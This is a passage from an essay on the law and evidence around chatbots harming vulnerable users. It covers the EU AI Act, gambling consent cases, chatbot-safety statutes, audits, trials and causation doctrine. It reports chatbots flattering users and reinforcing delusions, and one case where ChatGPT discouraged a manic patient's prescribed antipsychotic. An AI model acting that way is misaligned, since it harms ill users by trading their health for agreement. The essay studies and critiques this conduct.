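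The other elements are easier to satisfy. A distorting effect is enough, so nobody has to prove what the company intended. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explains the same phrase in the related ban on manipulation as requiring a substantial effect on a person's ability to decide, beyond lawful persuasion. Harm can build up over time, which fits the gradual injuries that Xu and colleagues describe. Likely harm also counts, so a regulator can act before harm occurs.

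One of the widows is 58, healthy and comfortably off. She is lonely and grieving, but she is not old or disabled, and her social and economic situation is ordinary. The Commission's guidelines exclude loneliness from Article 5(1)(b) because anyone may experience it. Over-indebtedness can qualify under the guidelines, so she might gain protection, but only after the upgrades had driven her into debt. The bereaved man might also fall outside the ban, since his illness began a few weeks ago and is not yet long-term.

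The ban on manipulation in Article 5(1)(a) is more likely to protect the widow, because it isn't limited to particular groups. It covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, leading to a decision that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. According to the European Commission, a technique can qualify even if the person notices it but cannot resist it. A system can also break the rule without anyone intending it to, for example by learning manipulation from its training data or from people's ratings. A chatbot that had learned to plead with users because pleading sells upgrades would fit that description well.

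Under its guidelines, the Commission would not treat manipulation as a breach if it is merely incidental and the provider has taken appropriate steps to prevent serious harm. That would protect a careful provider whose chatbot occasionally said the wrong thing to a grieving man. But the guidelines are not binding, and the EU's courts may read the Act differently.

### Judging a practice by the average member of a group

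The Commission suggests using an older law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, to help interpret the idea of distorted behaviour. Under the directive, a sales practice is usually judged by its likely effect on the average consumer. The exception is a practice likely to distort the behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group who are particularly vulnerable because of mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity. If the trader could reasonably foresee that effect, the practice is judged by its likely effect on the average member of that group.

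Testing for harm to a group's average member improves on the "adult of ordinary sensibilities" in the draft Online Safety Bill, but the result depends on how broadly a court defines the group. The chatbot's agreeable reply passes if the group is the thousand bereaved people who wrote to it, because their average member gained from the reply, but fails if the group is people in the first weeks of a psychotic illness, whose average member may be badly hurt.

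A provider can foresee how a reply will affect people with psychosis without knowing which users have it, just as a toy advertiser can foresee how an advertisement will affect children without knowing which viewers are children. A company would argue for the wider group on the grounds that it could not identify users with psychosis, but that argument should therefore fail.

A more basic limit is that the directive covers only economic decisions, such as whether to buy something or keep paying for it. It suits the widow, who bought upgrades, but hardly helps the bereaved man, who bought nothing. It also leaves out grief, unless a court stretches "credulity" to include it. Britain replaced these rules in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which adds the consumer's circumstances to the possible causes of vulnerability. That wording easily covers recent bereavement.

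### The marketing emails to a problem gambler

An English case shows how hard it is to protect a vulnerable adult through a general rule about consent. The claimant, known in court as RTM, was a problem gambler. Sky Betting and Gaming sent him about 1,389 marketing emails and he engaged with 98 per cent of them, according to the accountancy firm BDO's *High Court Ruling on Sky Betting and Gaming*. Insurance Journal's *Sky Betting Illegally Collected Gambler’s Data, Court Rules* (2025) reports that he lost more than £45,000 over almost ten years. Calvert and Gibson had sued their bookmakers for negligence, but RTM sued under data protection law, claiming that the company had tracked him and sent him marketing without his valid consent between 2017 and 2019.

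Mrs Justice Collins Rice decided in RTM's favour in the High Court on 23 January 2025. RTM had clicked "accept and close" on a notice about cookies, the small files that websites use to track visitors. In 2018 he had also ticked boxes saying he had read and accepted the company's policies, which he had not read. The judge thought the 2018 process would give the company reasonable evidence of consent from most customers. But she held that valid consent also depended on the customer's state of mind, or at least on a genuinely autonomous choice about whether to consent. RTM's clicks came from a craving to gamble, so in her view he had not consented freely enough. She accepted that even the best process would sometimes fail in this way, and held that the company had to bear the risk.

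The Court of Appeal reversed that decision on 21 April 2026 in *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor*. Lord Justice Warby, with whom the other two judges agreed, held that the test for consent is objective. The company must show that the customer did something that signalled agreement, and that the signal was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The customer's state of mind and any hidden vulnerability are irrelevant. Otherwise no company could be sure of obeying the law, and the problem would extend well beyond gambling, to companies that sell alcohol and to any company whose customer ticked a box because a blackmailer had told him to.

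The Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, and Sky Betting had both suggested a compromise in which consent might fail if the company knew, or should have known, that the customer had a gambling disorder. The judges also rejected this, partly because data protection law has a special rule for children. Below a certain age, a parent must give or authorise consent to online services, and the company must make reasonable efforts to check. Lord Justice Warby inferred that companies do not have to make similar efforts for other people. When lawmakers expressly protect one group, a court may conclude that they meant to leave others out.

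He did suggest two other arguments that could protect vulnerable people. If a customer tells the company about a condition that casts real doubt on his ability to choose freely, his click might not count as "unambiguous" consent. Using his data might also be unfair if the company knew or should have known that something had overcome his will. These arguments would suit many chatbot users better than they suit gamblers. The woman who told her chatbot about her bipolar disorder gave the provider this kind of notice. If she then agreed to personalised offers at four in the morning, the provider should hesitate to rely on her click.

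Sky Betting's victory stands for now, but RTM's claims about unfairness still have to go back to the High Court. He has also asked the Supreme Court to decide whether consent has a subjective element, and whether the Court of Appeal treated him fairly. The UK Supreme Court's *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026) records that the court gave him permission to appeal in part on 28 September 2026, but does not specify on which points.

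### Crisis protocols, reminders and lawsuits

Some newer laws deal with chatbots directly. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) compares laws in New York and California, an Australian code and OpenAI's own policies, and sorts their measures into three kinds. "Locks and blocks" limit who can use a chatbot and what it can produce. Relational measures try to prevent unhealthy attachment. Accountability measures make companies answer to others for what they do. The American laws target companion chatbots, though California's probably also covers ChatGPT.

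New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companies to make reasonable efforts to detect users who express suicidal thoughts or an intention to harm themselves, and to refer them to crisis services. California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, requires a protocol to stop a chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, including referrals to crisis services. These duties protect users of any age. SB 243 adds others for users whom the company knows to be minors, including reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. Because these additional duties apply only when the company knows a user is a minor, they give it some reason not to find out users' ages.

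China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025. It appears to have issued a final version in April 2026, which may differ in detail. Under the draft, a human must take over the conversation when a user says outright that they intend to kill themselves, and the company must try to reach the user's guardian or emergency contact. The draft also requires children to have a guardian's consent to use a chatbot for emotional companionship.

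The American laws address the user's relationship with the chatbot mostly through reminders. New York requires companies to tell every user that the chatbot is not human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. California requires a similar reminder every three hours for known minors, with a suggestion that they take a break. It requires a notice for adults only if a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human.

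Fraser and colleagues think such reminders are worth having because they impose little burden, but doubt they will do much. People can become deeply attached to a chatbot even when they know what it is. The widow does not believe that her companion is a person, so telling her that it isn't will not change how she feels. The timing of the reminders can also miss heavy use. If she talks to the chatbot for 90 minutes at a time, five times a day, she may see only one notice in seven and a half hours.

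The Chinese draft goes much further. It calls for a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use, and bars companies from designing services to replace human contact or create dependence. Companies must also be able to assess users' emotions and dependence, and to intervene when they find extreme emotion or addiction. The draft names elderly people as a group and forbids services that imitate their relatives.

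The duty to assess emotions is the most likely of these rules to help the bereaved man, because it applies even if a user is not a child and does not mention suicide. But the privacy objection to monitoring is stronger in China, where users might reasonably fear what the authorities would do with the records.

Accountability requirements vary more. California makes companies publish their crisis protocols and, from July 2027, report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on how many referrals they made. That number will be hard to interpret, because it could rise if more users were in crisis, if detection improved, or if the software flagged more harmless text, such as song lyrics.

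California also lets anyone injured by a violation sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York's statute gives enforcement to the state's attorney general, who can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. A New York family would therefore have to rely on the older law of negligence and product liability, although Fraser and colleagues write that New York created a right to sue similar to California's. They also point out that the cost and stress of a lawsuit deter many people even when they can sue.

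They consider Australia's code better on accountability. It requires complaint procedures, annual compliance reports and dedicated safety staff, and carries penalties of up to A$49.9 million. OpenAI has gone further than any of the laws they studied in responding to emotional reliance, but nobody can enforce its promises. They would combine the best of each regime and add a general duty of care, since any list of specific duties will miss some harms.

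That last proposal gives up much of what makes fixed rules attractive. Fraser and colleagues acknowledge that providers would press for clarity, and that similar pressure turned Britain's original plan for a broad online duty of care into fairly specific rules. They would keep the specific rules but not let a company treat compliance as proof that it had taken enough care. This seems right for the bereaved man, because a chatbot could refer every suicidal user to a crisis line, remind him every three hours that it was software, and still tell him to trust his brother's orders.

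### The GUARD Act and federal pre-emption

In October 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, a federal bill that would ban companies from offering companion chatbots to minors and require them to verify every user's age. Chatbots would have to disclose that they were not human at the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes. Companies could face fines of up to $100,000 for knowingly or recklessly offering chatbots that encourage suicide or draw minors into sexual conduct. Because recklessness would be enough, the bill would avoid the problem of proving intention that arises under the Online Safety Act. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill. Like the AI LEAD Act, it will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends.

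Congress could also override, or pre-empt, state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order in which he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked his advisers to draft a federal law to replace them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and Congress does not appear to have passed a general override.

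The order said that the proposed federal law should not override state child-safety laws. If Congress did this, California's rules for minors would probably survive, but the reminders and crisis referrals that New York requires for adults would be at greater risk. Adults in crisis would again be less protected because lawmakers had named minors instead.

### Whether age is a good stand-in for vulnerability

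Children are the group that lawmakers name most often, but critics object that age is a poor guide to who will be hurt. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users, of whom 1 million are under 18, and 3 in 1,000 of the children are susceptible, twice the rate among adults. Then 3,000 children and 13,500 adults would be susceptible. A rule covering only children would miss about 82 per cent of the susceptible users and restrict 997,000 children who were not susceptible. The real rates are unknown, but the result will usually be similar on any service with a mostly adult audience.

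Fraser and colleagues also think a fixed category cannot capture vulnerability, because it arises from a person's situation and relationships, including the relationship with the chatbot. But they call young people the clearest case for special protection, because adolescents are still learning how to form relationships and are easily influenced by persuasive technology.

Age rules have better defenses against the critics than the claim that children are more fragile. A company can apply an age rule without assessing a user's mental health, and users can find out in advance how the rule affects them. The argument that adults are responsible for their own choices does not apply to a 13-year-old, so lawmakers can protect him without first settling that dispute. How much the other 997,000 children lose depends on what the rule does. If they can still use a version without romance or sexual content,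 most lose little, but a complete ban would also take away homework help and, for some, a source of comfort.

These replies justify protecting children, but they do not explain why an adult with the same illness should get less help. An age rule can also hurt the children it covers if a company applies it abruptly. Fraser and colleagues want companies to bring in restrictions gradually, with adequate notice, because some children will already depend on the chatbot. When Character.AI decided in October 2025 to end open-ended chats for under-18s, it reduced their daily time in stages but gave them less than a month, which is little time for a teenager who has confided in the same character for a year.

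## Whether the chatbot causes the harm

Almost every rule that protects susceptible users assumes that chatbots cause some of the harm. Karthik Sarma, a trainee psychiatrist in San Francisco, warns against assuming this too quickly. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, he mentions a patient with bipolar disorder who showers often during manic episodes, which is an early sign of the mania and not its cause. Long nights with a chatbot may also be an early sign of illness, because someone who is becoming psychotic may want to talk about their delusions, and a chatbot will always answer.

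Sarma also considers the possibility that such a man would have fallen ill anyway, but that the chatbot made the episode worse or brought it on sooner. He thinks a chatbot is unlikely to trigger psychosis or mania in someone with no underlying vulnerability, though he says nobody knows for sure.

If chatbots are merely used by people who are already becoming ill, and don't make them worse, liability punishes a company for harm it didn't cause, and those who say that adults are responsible for their own choices have the better case. The case for every other approach is stronger if chatbots do make illness worse, because a duty to act on warning signs, a self-imposed limit, a safer design or a regulator's rule could each prevent some injuries. The size of the effect also matters, since a safeguard that inconveniences a billion people has to prevent a good deal of harm to be worthwhile.

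### Audits with simulated users

Researchers can have software play a psychotic patient, since it would be unethical to send a real one to a chatbot to see whether it makes him worse. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine chatbots this way. The researchers wrote profiles for five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and a strong fear of abandonment. They combined each with six things a user might want, such as agreement with a belief or help with a risky plan. Each of the 30 simulated users talked to each chatbot three times, for up to ten exchanges, which produced 810 conversations. Anthropic's Claude models played the users and scored the replies from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

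Scores were highest for psychosis and mania and lowest for obsessive-compulsive disorder, and they rose as conversations went on. The researchers also simulated healthy adults who wanted the same six things, and the replies to these adults scored significantly lower.

One would expect this pattern if the harm depends on the user, but it has two possible explanations. The chatbots may have answered the ill users worse, or they may have given similar answers that the scoring model scored lower because the user was ill. In the opening example, the bereaved man received the same reply as the other 999. If his case is typical, a provider cannot solve the problem just by training its chatbot to treat ill users as well as it treats everyone else.

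Weilnhammer and colleagues also ran an experiment to test whether a bad reply affects later ones. They took the first reply in a conversation to score 7 or more, replaced it with a calmer one, and let the conversation continue. Over the next five exchanges, the chatbot's replies scored about 0.4 points lower than in the original version. One bad reply therefore makes later ones somewhat worse, but the experiment could not show how they affect a person who reads them.

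The software playing the users had instructions to provoke failures, so the audit is a poor guide to how often failures happen in ordinary use. The automated scores are also rough. When 27 clinicians rated some of the replies, their ratings correlated only loosely with the scores (0.49) and with each other (0.41).

All nine models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now out of date. Their scores differed greatly: Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02, GPT-5 averaged 3.02, and Grok 4 scored worst. Newer versions generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. A family suing over a death in 2025 needs evidence about the model their relative used, while a regulator writing rules for 2027 needs evidence about its successors.

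Real users do not usually set out to provoke a chatbot. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 47,000 messages from real conversations. Users of Replika and Character.AI had donated 145 of these conversations, and 386 came from a study in which 110 people talked weekly for four weeks to a chatbot running GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. The researchers sorted users' messages by the kind of distress or belief they expressed, and estimated how likely each chatbot was to respond in various ways. When users described inner distress, GPT-4.1 was 30 percentage points more likely than Replika to offer advice.

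Over the four weeks, GPT-4.1 asked distressed users fewer and fewer follow-up questions. In a more tentative comparison, it also asked fewer questions of people who had scored high for depression, anxiety and loneliness before the study. That is worrying, because asking is often the easiest way to find out whether someone is in danger. But the study measured only what the chatbots wrote, so it cannot show whether these users fared worse than others.

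Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, tested more recent models in June and July 2026. They and three mental health support workers from London wrote a 21-message conversation about everyday things like cooking and replying to a friend. The user also mentions five worrying details, such as poor sleep and loss of appetite. In one version the user mentions all five in the last message, and in the other the user mentions them one at a time. The support workers decided how strongly a chatbot should respond, and their answer was nearly always the same for both versions.

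The models did much worse when the details came up gradually. GPT-5.5 met the support workers' standard in 59 per cent of conversations when it received all the details together, but in only 3 per cent when they were spread out. Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 and Llama 4 Maverick fell to between 3 and 6 per cent. Claude Opus 5 fell from 97 to 87 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 5 from 68 to 59. The researchers tested the models with reasoning switched off and without the instructions and filters that companies add to their products, so the products may do better. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

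These are mostly failures to help, and courts are reluctant to impose liability for those. A family suing over such a failure would also have to prove that a better reply would have changed what happened, and a depressed man who is told to see his doctor may not go.

### Trials with ordinary users

A trial can show cause and effect in people. If researchers randomly assign people to different chatbots, the groups should otherwise be alike, so a lasting difference between them probably comes from the chatbots.

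In 2025, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran one of the first large trials. For four weeks, 981 people used ChatGPT with GPT-4o. The researchers varied whether people typed or spoke, how engaging the voice was, and whether the conversations were personal. None of these differences significantly affected loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use.

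People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on all four measures. Peart and colleagues cite this as a sign that chatbots affect users' lives outside the conversation, but people who are already lonely may talk to chatbots more. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, as *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) points out, so it could not show whether using one was better or worse than not using one.

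Later trials have found small effects. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, also an old model by now, to make some versions warm and eager for a relationship and others formal and distant. They had 2,028 British adults each talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. People who talked to the warmer versions felt about 6 points sadder, on a 100-point scale, when conversations ended. They also found the warmer versions more engaging at first, but that advantage shrank from 11 points to 4. Kirk and colleagues compare this to addiction, in which people go on wanting something they enjoy less and less. The month of conversations did not discernibly improve users' mental or social health.

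Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, gave 1,364 American adults an agreeable chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none for three weeks. Those with the agreeable chatbot rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one, but spent no less time with other people. A difference of 0.19 points is much less serious than an illness, though it might matter more to someone who started with only one friend. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles, and 55 per cent most wanted to continue with the agreeable chatbot. A company that follows its users' preferences will therefore tend to build the agreeable version, even though it left people slightly less satisfied with their social lives.

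Other trials found no harm or some benefit. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises one in which 183 people either talked to an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a trial of Flourish, a wellbeing app for students. Students with the app had a faster fall in loneliness than those without it, and their resilience improved. The benefit did not differ significantly between students who started with better or worse mental health. This is a reason not to assume that chatbots are bad for everyone with poor mental health, although an app designed for wellbeing may behave quite differently from a general-purpose chatbot.

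In a survey for the charity Mental Health UK, which Peart and colleagues cite, users reported more dramatic effects, both good and bad. Of 2,000 British adults, 37 per cent had used a chatbot to support their mental health. Of those users, 20 per cent said it had helped them avoid a possible crisis, and 9 per cent said it had triggered thoughts of suicide or self-harm. That is roughly 150 people helped and 65 harmed, if all of them were right about the cause. But some people in each group would have had the same outcome without a chatbot.

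None of these trials can settle whether chatbots worsen psychosis. Researchers usually exclude people who are seriously unwell, for good ethical reasons, and a sample of the general public contains very few of them. If OpenAI's estimate of 0.07 per cent applied to the 2,028 people in the British trial, only one or two of them would have shown signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. The chatbot could have made one of them ill enough to need hospital care without noticeably changing the trial's average result.

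### Patients' records

Doctors' notes describe real people who became ill. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at a large medical centre in Tennessee. They looked for mentions of AI between December 2022 and April 2026 in the notes of patients with a psychotic disorder. They judged that using a chatbot had made the psychosis worse in 28 cases, or about one in 7,700 of all the people who had received mental health care there.

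In 18 of the 28 cases, the chatbot seemed to have amplified symptoms the patient already had. It seemed to have brought on new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases. This fits Sarma's view that chatbots are more likely to worsen an illness than to cause one.

Seventeen of the 28 patients were in their first episode of psychosis, like the bereaved man in the opening example. Another 17 patients had used AI for harmless purposes such as finding recipes, and only three of them were in a first episode. The early weeks of an illness may therefore be especially dangerous, and they are also when self-exclusion and disclosure protect people least. But the comparison is unreliable, because doctors have little reason to record that a patient looked up a recipe, and they may ask more questions of someone they have never treated before.

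The dates are also hard to interpret. Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a since-replaced model known for flattering its users. But by then far more people were using chatbots, and doctors had begun to hear that chatbots might be a problem.

OpenAI's figure of 0.07 per cent measures something different from the 0.013 per cent that Bergson and colleagues report, although they write that their figure "converges" with it. OpenAI counted users who showed signs of psychosis or mania in a single week, whatever the cause, while Bergson and colleagues counted, over more than three years, patients whose notes linked a worsening of their condition to a chatbot. Their count is probably too low, because doctors do not routinely ask about chatbots.

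Aarhus University's *New research* describes a similar search of the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark. The researchers found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have had harmful consequences, most often worse delusions, and 32 who seemed to have used chatbots constructively, for example to understand their illness or relieve loneliness. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the psychiatrist who led the study, says that it does not prove a causal link, but that chatbots are risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. Doctors can reasonably warn patients based on a suspicion, but a court needs proof before it awards damages.

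Neither study compared its patients with similar patients who did not use chatbots. Research on users' own transcripts has the same weakness. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported on an analysis which found that chatbots frequently reinforced delusional users' beliefs. Because the analysis began with delusional people, it could not show how many others had received similar replies and stayed well.

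### One patient's transcript

A single case can show in detail how a chatbot might make someone worse. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history who took psilocybin mushrooms, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at an event. Over the next six nights he slept about five hours in total and came to believe that his brain had been perfected and that scientists should study it. He spent much of that week talking to ChatGPT (running GPT-4o).

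He later gave the doctors a transcript. ChatGPT had given him some sensible advice, such as to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. But it also told him he was "not lost in delusion" and played down the possibility that he was manic, even after he reached hospital. It discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic his doctors had prescribed. He refused the drug in the emergency department and said a chatbot's advice had influenced him. The doctors then detained him under the Mental Health Act.

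Shah and Morrin think the drugs are the more likely cause of his illness, and call any contribution from ChatGPT speculative. He got better in hospital, where his care plan banned ChatGPT, but he was also sleeping, receiving treatment and no longer taking drugs. He himself believes the technology amplified his vulnerability. He later gave the same prompt to a different language model and got a reply advising him to speak to a doctor. A lawyer would see that as evidence that a safer design was available, although one reply from another model at a later date is weak support.

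In other cases, it is harder to tell whether the chatbot caused the harm. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who began spending most evenings with a chatbot after doctors had diagnosed psychosis. The chatbot cannot have started his illness, though it might have slowed his recovery. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose phone held thousands of chatbot messages from the three months before she went to hospital. The chatbot had suggested that she had supernatural powers, but she also had a fever, a racing heart and bouts of confusion, which can be signs of a physical illness.

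*The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use language models, concludes that such reports can suggest how a chatbot might reinforce delusions but cannot establish that it does. They are still worth collecting, because only a dated transcript can show what a patient believed before the chatbot agreed with him. Østergaard puts these reports first among the three lines of research he proposes in Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*.

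### But-for causation and material contribution

A court applying the but-for test compares what happened with what would probably have happened if the company had supplied a careful chatbot, not with a world without chatbots. The trial by Ibrahim and colleagues comes closest to this because it compared an agreeable chatbot with a neutral one.

Statistics alone can satisfy the test only if the bad design more than doubles the risk. Suppose 1,000 people with early signs of psychosis use a chatbot that reinforces delusions, and 150 of them end up in hospital, where 100 would have ended up even with a careful chatbot. The bad design caused the other 50 admissions, so each of the 150 has a one in three chance of being someone it harmed. If no other evidence distinguishes them, all 150 will lose their claims. If 250 had ended up in hospital, the chance would be 60 per cent and all of them could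 win, including the 100 who would have gone there anyway. Nobody has measured how much a badly designed chatbot raises the risk of psychosis, so nobody has shown that the increase is large enough.

English law does not always require claimants to prove that they would have escaped harm if the defendant had not been at fault. In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), Wardlaw, a steel dresser, developed lung disease from breathing silica dust at work. The dust came from two sources, and his employer was at fault for only the smaller one. The House of Lords still held the employer liable because dust from that source had made a material contribution to the disease, meaning one that was more than negligible.

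That rule seems to suit mental illness, which often has several causes working together. A man might become psychotic after a bereavement, a week without sleep and a month of conversations with an agreeable chatbot, and no doctor could say which of them was decisive. Luke Ashton's family alleged that Betfair had materially contributed to his death, but the judge did not decide the question.

The claimant must still prove that the chatbot contributed to the harm. In *Holmes v Poeton Holdings* (2023), a factory worker developed Parkinson's disease after his employer exposed him to unsafe levels of a solvent. The Court of Appeal accepted that a material contribution can be enough even when an illness cannot be divided between its causes. The worker lost because the evidence linked the solvent with the disease but did not prove that the solvent caused it. A chatbot claimant who relied on the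 28 patients in Tennessee would meet the same objection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states only that emerging research indicates that chatbots may interact with existing mental health problems.

A claimant who wins on this basis may also receive less compensation. In *BAE Systems v Konczak* (2017), the Court of Appeal told judges in psychiatric injury cases to look for a sensible way, however rough, to separate the harm the employer caused from harm with other causes. A chatbot provider might therefore pay for only the last two months of an episode.

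In California, juries ask whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, as the jury did in *K.G.M.* The conduct need not be the only cause. But under the standard instruction, it is usually not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it, so the but-for test still applies in most cases. OpenAI will probably rely on that test in the Raine case by pointing to Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts, and it may also argue that suicide is an intervening act.

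On present evidence, a claim that a chatbot caused someone's psychosis would probably fail under either test. A claim that it made an existing illness worse is more likely to show a material contribution, if the family has transcripts, dated medical records, and a psychiatrist who can explain how the replies worsened the symptoms. Narrow claims are the easiest to prove. Shah and Morrin's patient could say that he refused a drug partly because ChatGPT advised against it, and a court might well believe him. But he agreed to take it on a ward, so he could claim only for a short delay in treatment. A manic woman who sold her house because a chatbot had praised the plan could prove a much larger loss in the same way.

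### The missing trial

The most useful study would recruit people at high risk of psychosis, randomly assign them to the ordinary version of a chatbot or a more cautious one, and follow their health for a year. If 15 per cent of the first group and 12 per cent of the second became seriously ill, the researchers would need about 2,000 people in each group to have a four in five chance of detecting the difference. If they recruited from the general public instead, and the rates were 10 and 8 in 10,000, they would need about 350,000 in each group.

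The smaller trial is hard to justify ethically. A doctor may assign patients at random only if she does not know which option is better for them, and the audits already give her reason to think that an agreeable chatbot is worse for people with delusions. She would also have to intervene if a participant got worse, which would prevent some of the harm she was trying to measure. Many people in the early stages of psychosis do not think they are ill and would not volunteer. Those who volunteered could use a different chatbot at home, and by the end of the year the company would probably have replaced the version she was testing.

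In a more modest study, Sarma's research group is asking patients at the university's psychiatric clinics to share their chatbot logs, which it will compare with what doctors know about the patients' mental health. If the logs go back far enough, they may show whether heavy use tends to begin before or after symptoms. The study will not show what would have happened with a more careful chatbot.

A large provider could run the bigger trial fairly easily, because it already releases updates to some users before others. It could choose at random who received a safer model first and compare the two groups a few months later. But it doesn't see hospital admissions, so it would need users' permission to consult their medical records, and those who refused might differ from those who agreed. It would also be reluctant to find out the answer while families are suing it, because a finding that the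 older model had put people in hospital would be strong evidence against it.

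## Whether providers can tell who is vulnerable

Even if chatbots make some people's illnesses worse, a provider can take special care of those people only if it can identify them. A duty that begins when the company knows of a danger depends on identifying them, as does any safeguard that applies only to some users. A safer design for everybody does not, because the bereaved man would get the same careful reply as the other 999. If detection works badly, lawmakers have to choose between changing the product for everyone and accepting some injuries. If it works well, chatbot providers can no longer use the argument that helped the makers of *Dungeons & Dragons*, that they could not examine the mental state of every player.

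Software can fairly easily detect that a user has written about wanting to die. Telling whether the user is ill is harder, and predicting what he will do is harder still.

### How many flags are right

Suppose 1,000,000 people use a chatbot in a week and 1,500 of them show signs of suicidal planning, the share that OpenAI estimated. A detector that catches 90 per cent of the 1,500 and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else would flag 1,350 people who show the signs and 9,985 who don't. Only about 12 per cent of its flags would be right, even though it would classify 99 per cent of users correctly.

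Most of the flags are wrong because the sign is so rare. Catching all 1,500 people would barely help, since only 13 per cent of the flags would then be right. Cutting the share of other users who are wrongly flagged from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would make 57 per cent of the flags right, but a stricter detector usually misses more people. If it caught only 60 per cent of the 1,500, about 47 per cent of its flags would be right and it would miss 600 people.

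Whether 12 per cent precision is good enough depends on what the provider does next. The detector raises about 7.4 false alarms for each correct one, so a response does more good than harm only if it helps a correctly flagged user more than 7.4 times as much as it hurts a wrongly flagged one. In the opening example, a more guarded reply left an ordinary user half a point worse off, so it would need to help each correctly flagged user by more than 3.7 points. If the provider instead calls the police, and a needless visit harms someone by 50 points, the visits would have to help correctly flagged users by more than 370 points on average, even though many of them would not be in immediate danger.

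The chatbot can also question flagged users before the provider takes any drastic step. Suppose it asks all 11,335 of them directly whether they are thinking of killing themselves, and 80 per cent of those who are planning suicide say yes, along with 2 per cent of the others. That leaves 1,080 people in danger and about 200 who are not, so 84 per cent of the remaining flags are correct. The provider has still missed 420 of the original 1,500, including 270 who denied it when asked, but most of the users flagged by mistake have only had to answer one awkward question.

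### Predicting suicide from medical records

Medicine has a poor record of predicting suicide. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies of algorithms, most of which worked from health records. In studies that followed groups of people over time, the algorithms flagged 45 per cent of those who later died by suicide and 5 per cent of those who did not. About 6 per cent of the people flagged later died by suicide.

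Many of those studies covered psychiatric patients, who are at higher risk than most people. In the general population, about one person in 10,000 dies by suicide each year. Among a million people, an algorithm with the same error rates would correctly flag 45 of the 100 who would die by suicide that year and wrongly flag 49,995 others.

Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues are more hopeful in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (2025). They found five models that performed well on new groups of people, although nearly all the tests had serious weaknesses. They also note that mental health services have to decide whom to help first, and rely on clinicians' judgement if they have no model. Clinicians miss many people too. Peart and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. At their last contact, staff had judged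 88 per cent of them to be at low or no immediate risk.

Spittal and colleagues conclude that hospitals should assess the needs of every patient who has self-harmed, and should not use algorithms to decide who gets the most help. The argument for designing chatbots to be safe for everyone is similar. But a chatbot provider has an easier job than a hospital, because it can respond to what a user is saying now without predicting what they will do next year.

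### Detecting distress in conversations

OpenAI has published no error rates for its detector. The most detailed figures come from Ash, a chatbot that Slingshot AI built for mental health support. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited 20,000 conversations from users who had agreed to share their data. Four of the paper's six authors work for Slingshot.

Clinicians read a random sample of 600 conversations without seeing the software's assessments and found six that involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The language model that the researchers used as an auditor had flagged all six, along with five others, so 55 per cent of its flags were correct.

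That is much better than 12 per cent, but mainly because the sign was more common. One Ash conversation in 100 involved suicide or self-harm, whereas OpenAI's estimate for suicidal planning is one user in 667. If the auditor made errors at the same rates among the million users in the example, only about 15 per cent of its flags would be right. Someone who has ten conversations in a week also gives the software ten chances to make a mistake. Six cases are too few to show how many the auditor would miss, and it could catch as few as 54 per cent.

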